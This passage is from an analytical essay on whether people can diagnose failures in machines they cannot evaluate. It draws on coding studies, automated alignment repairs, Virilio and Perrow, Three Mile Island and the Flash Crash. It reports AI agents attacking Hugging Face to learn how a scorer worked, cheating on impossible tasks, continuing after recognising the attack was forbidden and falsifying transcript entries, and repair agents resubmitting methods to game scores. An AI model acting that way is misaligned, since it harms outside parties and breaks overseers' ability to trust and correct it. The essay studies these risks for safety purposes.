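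One interviewee thought the distrust would pass. When compilers (programs that translate code into instructions for a chip) were new, people wanted to check the machine code themselves, and hardly anyone does now. The comparison is only partly right. Engineers can test whether a compiler has translated code correctly because the code defines precisely what the program should do. A request in English usually leaves many gaps, which the agent fills with guesses that nobody may have checked.

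Another proposal is to stop maintaining old code. A team would keep the specification and tests, and have a machine write the software again whenever it needs to change. More respondents (67.1%) rated this effective. People would not have to understand the code, but they would need a very good specification. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees also said that much of what a team knows about its software exists only in people's heads. If nobody wrote down why an invoice program rounds down for one customer, the next version may well round up.

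*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how much understanding programmers lose when they use a chatbot. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a finished version of the third, and asked the participant to find them.

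| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The chatbot saved participants about ten minutes of programming, and they then spent only half a minute longer searching for errors. But they missed 20% of the errors, compared with 11.5% without it. They tested the chatbot's code no more than their own, even though they knew it less well, and ten admitted they had checked it only superficially. Those who relied most on generated code and put the least effort into the task took the longest to find each error.

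The difference between the first two rows is fairly small, and the main statistical test only just reached significance. The difference may also partly reflect memory, since participants said they had simply remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own programs and 34% of those in the chatbot's. Each program was a single small method, and an agent that writes a whole application would probably leave its user knowing much less. Even so, participants understood the chatbot's code better than code they had never seen. Programmers have always had to repair code written by strangers, although they could often ask the person who wrote it.

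### What investigators could reconstruct

Investigators of a large AI incident may have to rely on machines. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

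The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their written reasoning. They used these to reconstruct the order of events and established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. To check how complete their data were, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent behind each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

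No person could have read all of this in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At 250 words a minute, reading one million tokens takes about 50 hours, so reading 1,300 transcripts of even that length would take more than 30 working years. The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers took a while to notice some of these errors, and they expect that others remain.

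The researchers were cautious about motive, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They relied on the reasoning that the agents wrote while working, which can leave out what really influenced a model. Other AI agents selected and summarised many of the passages, and the researchers noticed that these summarisers tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries falsified by the agents under study, although the only falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious tests.

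The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind the other 95%, so the researchers couldn't put it back in the same situation to see what it would do.

The investigators found part of a cause. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve by the permitted method, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. A developer can remove those tasks, but their presence doesn't explain why the models responded by cheating, or why they carried on when they recognised that the attack was out of bounds. The agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how to change it. Shortly before agreeing to that scope, METR had called for investigations into whether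 misbehaviour goes back to particular training runs and whether the developer's countermeasures would deal with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes the AI analysts made. If so, people could have understood the incident unaided, but not in the time they had.

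### Ten repairs by machine

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that machines can make good repairs. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten alignment failures, unwanted behaviours such as deceiving users, flattering them or giving in to tricks that get around a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed ways of retraining a small open model, tried them and shared their results. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one chip.

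Three to five public tests measured each failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the repair had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model was honest in 60% of cases before the repair and in 80% afterwards, the repair closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is calculated by multiplying them together and taking a root. A repair that closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to make progress on every test.

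The researchers also guarded against repairs that only fit the tests. They rejected any that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents, and the leading repair beat the unrepaired model on all ten hidden tests. The repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour. When the agents worked with only one visible test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

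The agents' best repairs did better than proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' winning repairs was the best of roughly 150. A repair can also reduce a failure without eliminating it. In some of the runs on flattery, for example, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

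People could understand these repairs up to a point. Before training began, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and a monitor rejected the attempt if the code did something materially different. A researcher can therefore read what the agent did and why it expected this to work. Many of the methods would look familiar to her. Of the methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which builds on a previously published idea. But the methods grew more complex over time. The agents wrote 1,601 papers, and the researchers didn't test how well people understood them. The papers also describe the training but not what it changed inside the network, so a reader can't tell from them whether the cause of the failure is gone.

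The hidden tests and simulated conversations were new to the repaired models, but nobody trained an adversary specifically to defeat each repair. Tseng and colleagues exposed the failed defences in Go by training such adversaries, which gives some reason for caution about these repairs. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

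Still, this is evidence against a strong version of premise 4. Machines made the repairs, and people could judge them fairly well by results because they already knew what the ten failures looked like and had ways to measure them.

### The regress of repair

Suppose a machine fails in a way that people can't diagnose, so they use a second machine to repair it. If they can't judge the repair, they can use a third to check it, but then they need a reason to trust the third. Forster's characters faced this problem when the Mending Apparatus itself needed mending.

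Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues describe a version of the problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They criticise a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people make the next generation safe. They worry about research that looks convincing but contains a serious error that neither people nor agents notice. People would then be confident in a system that isn't safe, and that system would help build the next one. The paper sets aside cases where an agent sabotages the work, or where everyone looks for a solution and knows they haven't found one.

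More checkers help only if they reach their views independently, like the minister's hydrologists. If one faulty repair in twenty looks right to every model trained on similar data, adding more of these models can't bring the share of missed faults below 5%. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents that made the repairs, the monitors that approved their code and the reviewer that checked for cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewer confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a winning repair, but the count can't include cheating that the monitors missed.

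The regress ends when people can judge some step without relying on another machine's evaluation. In Go, the rules determine who won. If a program has a precise specification, a small proof checker that experts have read can verify that a repair meets that specification. A person may also be able to confirm a specific flaw in a repair even if she couldn't have assessed the whole repair.

People can also escape the regress by restoring an older version or halting the system instead of attempting a repair. A five-second pause in futures trading helped end the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Neither measure requires a diagnosis, but both require somebody to notice the failure in time. Restoring an older version also becomes impractical once people depend on what the newer one does. A hospital might be able to go back to last month's program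 for reading scans, but probably not to the one from ten years ago.

Nobody has yet written tests for some failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have no goal to work towards in such cases, and that a failure too minor to test for in today's models could become dangerous in more capable ones. They suggest training a model to predict which new failures are likely, and building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test. Both might well help. People could compare the predictions with the failures that later turn up, but only with those that somebody notices.

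## Whether such failures are inevitable: Virilio and Perrow

Paul Virilio, a French theorist of cities and technology, also wanted people to look for new kinds of failure before they happen. He argued that every technology brings its own accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems, such as nuclear power stations, are bound to have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these "normal accidents". If the same is true of machines whose work people can't evaluate, better oversight could make incomprehensible failures rarer but not rule them out.

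### The ship and the shipwreck

Virilio's best-known idea is that inventing the ship also meant inventing the shipwreck. His essay *The Museum of Accidents* (1986) extends the idea to trains and derailments, aircraft and air crashes, and electricity and electrocution. He wrote it as a new science museum opened in Paris, shortly after the space shuttle Challenger exploded on live television, and complained that such museums celebrated success and hid failure.

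Virilio borrowed his terms from Aristotle, who used "substance" for a thing that exists in its own right, such as a person, and "accident" for something that happens to be true of it. One of Aristotle's examples is a man who digs a hole for a plant and finds treasure. Digging doesn't usually turn up treasure, and Aristotle concluded that there could be no science of accidents. In *Pure War* (Semiotext(e), 2008), Virilio claims that this order is now reversing, so that the accident becomes necessary and the substance contingent. One might say, for example, that derailments continue as long as there are railways, even though individual trains come and go. He also thought that simulators had made a science of accidents possible, because they let engineers study a disaster without causing one.

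The slogan doesn't show that shipwrecks are inevitable, only that they depend on there being ships. People could build only one ship, sail it once around a harbour and put it in a museum.

Virilio also thought that accidents were growing in scale. Unlike a derailment, which happens in one place, an integral accident spreads through connected systems and sets off other accidents. In an interview with Le Monde, which Armitage (2008) circulated as *Paul Virilio on the Financial Crisis*, he called the 2008 stock market crash the perfect integral accident. Its victims were the hundreds of thousands of people who were going to lose their homes. He blamed speed, because news and money now cross the world almost instantly and people everywhere react at the same moment. He thought their fears had become synchronised too.

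As a remedy, Virilio proposed a museum of accidents, which would expose the accident "in order not to be exposed to it". A version of it opened at the Fondation Cartier in Paris in November 2002, with photographs, films and installations about disasters such as plane crashes and earthquakes. In a later essay also called *The Museum of Accidents*, Virilio (2006) said the museum's purpose was to avoid an integral accident on a planetary scale.

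### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call a technological accident inevitable may mean that the technology will arrive whatever anyone does, that it will bring its own type of accident, or that the accident will certainly happen. These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true without the others. A nuclear-powered airliner, for example, would have had its own type of accident, but nobody built one, so the accident never happened.

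Critics have accused Virilio of technophobia and of technological determinism, the belief that technology can't be stopped. Dawes (2020), in *Paul Virilio and Media Theory*, thinks both charges miss his purpose. Virilio's own statements mostly contradict the charge of determinism. He told Dumoucel in *Paul Virilio*, an interview for Vice magazine, that "to love is to choose", and complained that people now had to love progress whether they wanted to or not. Paolo Fabbri's obituary, *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, says that Virilio's work implied an urgent need to "dis-invent" things such as plastic and cars, which suggests he thought people could stop a technology.

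Virilio clearly believed that each technology has its own type of accident, but it is harder to say whether he thought the accident was certain to happen. In 1986 he called accidents "unusual and yet inevitable". According to ArtsJournal's *The Accidents Waiting To Happen*, his view was that only an accident's timing and consequences are now hard to predict. But he blamed the Challenger disaster on NASA's complacency, which makes sense only if NASA could have prevented it. He also told Le Monde that he did not believe the worst was unavoidable, and told Dumoucel that an end to humanity was "possible, but not certain".

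*Inventing the Shipwreck*, an essay by the historian Zachary Loeb in Real Life, offers a reading that fits most of these remarks. Virilio was certain that some planes would crash, but didn't think every plane would. He seems to have believed that people can't avoid all of a technology's accidents but may avoid the worst ones.

Even the claim that some accident will happen needs an assumption about how the risk changes. If a technology has a 1% chance of a disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is

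1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and over 500 years it exceeds 99%. But if people learn enough from near misses to halve the risk each year, the yearly chances add up to no more than

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

however long they use the technology. Certainty therefore requires a risk that doesn't fall quickly enough. Virilio gave no particular reason to expect that, but Perrow did.

### What the operators at Three Mile Island saw

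Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left two valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Within about ten seconds of the first pumps stopping, pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut itself down.

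The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The valve's indicator light had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve was closed, but the light showed only whether the system was sending a signal to open it. The operators also thought the reactor had too much water, because their gauge measured the level in a separate tank, where water was rising while the reactor ran dry, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Over a hundred alarms sounded in the first few minutes. About half of the reactor core melted, though little radiation escaped. Engineers took years to establish the extent of the damage.

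Perrow thought that two properties made accidents like this possible. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily see. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these never matter, but engineers can't test every combination of failures to find out which do. The other property is tight coupling, which means that one event leads quickly to the next, with no slack to give people time to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in the exam timetable can usually wait a few days to be fixed.

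Perrow also thought that the usual remedies conflict. Operators need the freedom to investigate and improvise when something unexpected happens, but tight coupling requires them to carry out prescribed responses immediately. Safety devices may not help either, because each one adds a part that can interact with the others. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

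Perrow called such accidents "normal" in the sense that dying is normal, although each person dies only once. He thought they were rare, but that even a rare nuclear accident could be bad enough to justify abandoning nuclear power.

Three Mile Island fits the broad definition of an incomprehensible failure because the operators knew that something was wrong but couldn't diagnose it before the damage was done. Investigators later worked out the sequence of events, so the accident was not beyond human understanding.

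The accident at Three Mile Island may not have been inevitable. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo urging it to warn its customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that such management failures explain the accident better than complexity does. Perrow could reply that there will always be a memo somebody should have read, and that its importance is obvious only afterwards, but this memo described almost exactly what later happened.

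### Airliners and aircraft carriers

Virilio's claim that an accident is certain can't be tested, because it gives no time limit or rate. Any disaster would confirm the claim, and until one happened its defenders could say that it hadn't happened yet. Crogan (1999) describes Virilio's theory of the accident as paradoxical, since Virilio treats accidents as unforeseeable but not as matters of chance. A defender could keep only the advice to ask, of any new machine, what its particular disaster would be. That advice can be useful without being falsifiable, but it doesn't support a claim that disasters are inevitable.

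Perrow's theory predicts that complex and tightly coupled systems will have more of these accidents than others. But it is hard to measure complexity and coupling without first looking at which systems had accidents.

Air travel seems to be a counterexample to both men's arguments. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Aircraft became far more complex over the same period. Virilio could answer that planes still crash. Perrow had a better answer, because he never proposed abandoning air travel. He thought it could keep improving, partly because there are so many flights to learn from. Controllers also keep aircraft apart, which loosens the coupling between them.

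Airlines reduced the risk largely because investigators could usually work out why a plane had crashed, and manufacturers could then change every aircraft of that type. This kind of learning makes the yearly chances in the calculation above add up to only 2%. If people can't diagnose a machine's failures, they lose this way of making the next one less likely. Incomprehensibility could therefore provide the reason that Virilio's claim lacks, though an incomplete one, since people can sometimes reduce failures by testing results alone, as KataGo's developer partly did.

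Some organisations also seem to avoid the accidents that Perrow would expect. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets in quick succession on a small, crowded deck. Many of the sailors are young, and much of the crew changes every year, yet serious accidents are rare. The crews train constantly and watch each other for mistakes. When things get busy, authority passes to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

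The political scientist Scott Sagan compared this research with Perrow's theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He studied the American nuclear arsenal, which looked like a success for high-reliability organisations because it had never had an accidental detonation. But he found a worrying number of near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

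Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better, though neither side can settle the matter by pointing to disasters that didn't happen. Carrier crews also have advantages that overseers of AI may lack. They know their equipment well, rehearse the same operations thousands of times, and can all see when a plane misses the deck.

### Chance that machines produce

In *Algorithmic Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Yuk Hui revised Virilio's theory for automated systems. He began with Aristotle's two meanings of "accident": a property that a thing could lack, and an event that happens by chance. Virilio thought the two meanings had merged in modern technology, where a disaster is both an event and a property of the machine.

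Hui adds another of Aristotle's distinctions, between two kinds of chance. Aristotle uses *tuché*, or luck, for chance events that happen to someone acting for a purpose, as when a man goes to the market for some other reason and meets someone who owes him money. When a stool falls over and lands on its feet, ready to sit on, he calls it *automaton*, because no purpose is involved. Hui thinks that automation now produces a new form of luck. People put more and more of their reasoning into machines to protect themselves from chance, and the machines then produce new surprises. His examples include the Flash Crash of 2010 and Wiener's warning about machines that learn.

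A program can run exactly as written and still cause a disaster that nobody intended. That is closer to an incomprehensible failure than a shipwreck is, since a ship sinks when a storm or a rock defeats the builder's plan. But Hui doesn't show that people would be unable to understand such a disaster. Another of his examples suggests that accidents can be harmless if people expect them. Amazon's engineers design its cloud services on the principle that "everything fails", so that when one computer breaks, others take over its work.

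### Half an hour in May

The Flash Crash is the best-documented test of these theories. On 6 May 2010, American share prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek debt. A large investor then began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The table lists the main events that American regulators later described.

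| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The investor's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price of the futures falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than they started with |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses trading for five seconds, and the price then begins to recover |
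| 2:45 to 3:00 | Buyers for many individual shares disappear, and some shares trade for a cent while others trade for $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The regulators published their explanation on 30 September. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes it, the investor could have handed the sale to a person but used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. When high-frequency traders then passed contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose even though hardly anyone new wanted to buy. The program treated the higher volume as a sign that the market could absorb more, so at 100,000 contracts a minute it would sell 9,000.

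Other safeguards made things worse. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved sharply. This was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped at once, few buyers were left. ForexLive (2010) reports that the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were also delayed, by 5 to 20 seconds or more, for more than five minutes from 2:44. This closely fits what Perrow described, because separate precautions combined in a way that no firm had planned and too quickly for anyone to follow.

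### What caused it

People recognised the crash immediately, but diagnosing it took much longer. The regulators' staff released preliminary findings after twelve days (*Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, 2010). According to FIA's *Special Report* (2010), the staff still had not identified the exact causes by 24 May. The final findings took almost five months, and others soon disputed them.

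The report didn't name the seller, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The company replied that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, 2010). The exchange pointed out that the order was only 1.3% of the day's trading in the contract, and that the seller sold more than half of it while prices were recovering. This makes it harder to blame the order for the whole collapse, though the earlier sales could still have started it.

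David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011) that trading had become dangerously one-sided in the hours before the crash, which drove buyers away. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014) that the measure behind this argument peaked after the crash, so it could hardly have given a warning.

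In 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. American prosecutors accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders that one intends to cancel, to make others think prices are about to move. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year. The official report had not given spoofing as a cause, and in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded that Sarao's orders probably didn't cause the crash. They blamed a large sale in an already fragile market.

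Most of these accounts agree that buyers withdrew and that automated trading sped up the fall. They disagree about why the buyers left, and about whether the crash would have happened without the large order or without Sarao. The regulators had detailed records of the trades, but these can't show what the market would have done under different conditions.

People had written most of the programs involved, and each firm presumably understood its own. The crash therefore lends little support to the premise that machines now produce procedures nobody wrote, but it does show that a failure can be very hard to diagnose even when its parts are comprehensible. People can still act without a full diagnosis, as regulators did when they introduced new trading pauses for individual shares. The pauses caused a problem of their own on 24 August 2015, when exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, making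 it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

### What Virilio adds

In *Accidentology*, the sociologist Steve Matthewman assesses Virilio's theory against the Flash Crash. He credits Virilio with drawing attention to accidents in highly connected societies, and treats the crash as a possible forerunner of the integral accident, which would strike everywhere at once. But he objects that Virilio prefers suggestion to evidence and produces a grand theory of "general conditions that do not exist". He also thinks that Virilio's focus on speed leads him to neglect wealth, and therefore to overlook how regularly the economic system itself produces crises.

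Virilio had answered a similar criticism in 2008, when he told Le Monde that anyone who looked only at profit would miss how far an economy of wealth had turned into an economy of speed. The five-second pause gives him some support, since slowing the market down was alone enough to help. But high-frequency traders are fast because speed earns them money, so it seems hard to study speed without studying profit. The Flash Crash was also hardly an integral accident, since it did not bring down other systems and most shares had recovered within half an hour. In *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*, Borch (2016) questions how much impact people attribute to the crash and asks why it became the standard example.

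The larger difficulty is that a technology can have its own accident without that accident being incomprehensible. When a ship hits an iceberg and floods, a naval architect can explain why it sank. The accident specific to machines that write their own procedures may be a failure nobody can evaluate, but that is a guess, and checking it would require evidence about overseers and machines.

Virilio came close to the subject when he told Dumoucel that he feared an "accident of knowledge", in which people lose what they know. But he said little about how that would happen. When Le Monde's interviewers said that most people found the stock market crash baffling, he replied that people could guess at what was going on, "and that is enough". He worried that incomprehension makes people afraid, but didn't consider that it might also stop them from repairing the damage.

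Virilio's idea of the integral accident is more useful, because it concerns time. An engineer might need a week to understand a faulty lending model. A single bank using the model can stop lending for that week. But if a thousand banks use it and other systems act on its decisions, a week may be too long to wait, and a failure that the engineer could have diagnosed becomes incomprehensible in practice.

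### Normal accidents in AI

Perrow's theory has been easier to apply to AI. In *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex, often opaque to their operators, quick to react to each other, and deployed under competitive pressure. He extended the argument to weapons in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), warning that such accidents make it harder to guarantee meaningful human control.

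Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy went further in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023). They expected more and more algorithms to interact directly, and concluded that a normal accident involving AI was only a matter of time. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together, has some of the features they had in mind. But those agents recognised that the attack was not allowed and carried on, and Perrow's theory does not account for parts that do this.

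The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich drew on the opposing tradition in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2019). He argued that people and AI should work together as a high-reliability organisation where mistakes could do great harm. The AI system should help by watching for anomalies and near misses, including in the behaviour of the people around it. This could well prevent some accidents, but only if a person or machine can recognise a near miss.

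Perrow would probably try to loosen the coupling instead, for instance by limiting which agents can communicate or making them wait before they act. Such measures can work without anyone understanding the agents, as the pause in futures trading did. However, the exchange knew when to pause because it could watch the price. A government with a thirty-year water plan would have plenty of time to stop and think, but no price to watch for signs that it should.

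## Whether this is a distinct kind of risk

If a government can't tell that its water plan is failing, it can't correct the plan, however much time it has. According to premise 5, a risk that prevents its own correction in this way differs in kind from other risks. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a difference in kind. Doctors usually treat two illnesses as separate diseases if they have different causes, produce different signs or need different treatment, and people can sort risks in the same way. One of these differences can be enough. Drug-resistant tuberculosis comes from the same bacterium as ordinary tuberculosis and causes the same cough, but the standard drugs don't cure it, so doctors test for it and treat it separately.

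Some other risks also make themselves harder to correct. Ransomware often deletes a company's backups before it locks the files, and a corrupt police force can block the investigation into its own corruption. In both cases, people may know what has gone wrong. So even if premise 5 is true, incomprehensible failures may only be another example of an existing kind of risk.

### Published lists of AI risks

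*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts these risks by source. In malicious use, someone intends the harm. In an AI race, competition pushes companies or armies to use unsafe systems or to hand control to them. Organisational risks are accidents caused by the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that build and use them. Rogue AIs are systems that people can't control. The paper has no category for failures that people can't understand. Such a failure might come under an AI race, organisational risks or rogue AIs, depending on whether it began with a rushed launch, a careless laboratory or a system pursuing a flawed goal.

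Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes risks by seven properties and suggests matching remedies. The properties include whether anyone intended the harm, whether the system did something harmful well or something useful badly, and whether one agent or several caused it. None of the seven covers whether people could recognise the failure or find its cause. Yet one of Chin's remedies for unintentional harm is to analyse the causes of incidents, which helps only if people can find them. Chin also mentions a classification that puts overreliance next to misalignment and single points of failure. Overreliance is fairly close to incomprehension, although people can also rely too much on a machine they could easily check.

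These lists are weak evidence either way. People draw them up for different purposes, and Chin calls the categories in this literature "fairly subjective". Comparing the risks directly is more informative.

| Risk | Cause | Usual signs | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | A part or a person fails | Visible damage | Find the cause and change the design |
| Misuse | Someone intends harm | Victims, traces of the attacker | Restrict access, catch the attacker |
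| Misaligned goals | Training produces aims that the developers didn't want | Behaviour that conflicts with instructions | Change the training, limit what the system can do |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Institutions stop needing people | A falling share of income and decisions for people | Rules that protect people's income and authority |
| Incomprehensible failure | Any of the above, with overseers who can't judge it | Possibly none | Independent checks, practised experts, limits on scale |

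Incomprehensible failures always start with some other problem, such as a flawed goal or a badly chosen test. When a bank's lending model rejects good customers, for example, the bank's inability to understand the model isn't the cause.

Incomprehension may still cause harm of its own by defeating several safeguards at once. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government rest on the unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A central bank knows far more about interest rates than most voters do, but legislators can question its governor, judges can review its actions, and economists elsewhere can object that it has misread inflation. These checks are independent because many people outside the bank understand its work. If a superintelligent system set interest rates for reasons nobody could follow, the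 checks would begin to fail together, since they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system. Having several checks would then add little protection over having one.

Rost's argument is about a system that nobody has built, and it rests on political theory rather than measurements. But engineers know the pattern well as common-cause failure. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled almost all the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The remedy is a backup without the shared weakness, such as a generator on higher ground. The equivalent for machines that people can't understand is a check that doesn't require understanding them, such as counting the borrowers who repay.

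### A better machine with more uncaught errors

The best case for treating incomprehensible failures as distinct is that they change the signs of trouble. An example with invented numbers shows how. A machine makes a million decisions a year, gets 0.1% of them wrong, and its overseers catch 95% of the errors. A better machine replaces it and gets only 0.02% wrong, but on cases so difficult that the overseers catch just 5% of the errors. The number that get through is

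decisions × error rate × share of errors missed

Old machine: 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50

New machine: 1,000,000 × 0.0002 × 0.95 = 190

The new machine makes a fifth as many errors as the old one, yet almost four times as many get through. Worse oversight doesn't always have this effect. The new machine makes 200 errors, so the share caught could fall from 95% to 75% before more got through than the old machine's 50.

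The managers don't see these totals, because they can count only the errors that someone catches. That count falls from 950 to 10, so the new machine looks 95 times as reliable when it is only five times as reliable. With most risks, people eventually see more incidents as a problem grows. Here the record improves partly because the overseers have got worse at catching errors, and nobody can tell from the record how much of the improvement comes from the better machine. Planting known errors would help if they were as hard to spot as the real ones.

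The example leaves out how much harm each error does. Suppose a caught error costs the company £100 and an uncaught one costs £500. The old machine's errors then cost £120,000 a year and the new machine's cost £96,000. If an uncaught error costs £1,000 instead, the old machine's errors cost £145,000 and the new machine's cost £191,000. The new machine is worse only if an uncaught error does more than about 6.7 times as much harm as a caught one, which seems likely for drug doses but unlikely for parking fines.

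It also matters whether the 190 errors are scattered or are one mistake that keeps hitting the same people. And a fall from 95% to 5% is extreme. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% after training on judgments of similar answers. At those rates, the old machine's 1,000 errors would let 410 through and the new machine's 200 only 130. The new machine would be clearly better, even though people were worse at judging it. (In the experiment itself, the training hardly reduced the number of wrong answers.)

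### How local failures might add up

A company can have 190 uncaught errors a year without endangering civilisation. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that four steps each need a separate explanation: an initial failure, its spread, the failure of people's attempts to stop it, and the loss of any way to recover. Evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others.

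The AI researcher Paul Christiano described one possible route in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works best on measurable goals, but much of what people want is hard to measure. For example, a city can count reported crimes but not all crimes. Suppose it asks a machine to reduce reported crime, and the machine does so by making crimes tedious to report. When the city notices, it adds a survey of victims. The machine then finds ways to improve the survey answers, and the city fixes that too. Christiano thought people could keep making such fixes for a while, but that the fixes would eventually become too hard for them to devise, and machines would have to find them by trial and error. He thought attempts to correct the problem would eventually meet resistance from millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

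*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out that this story depends on the gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals being much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. Human institutions already have this gap; police forces, for example, have manipulated their crime figures.

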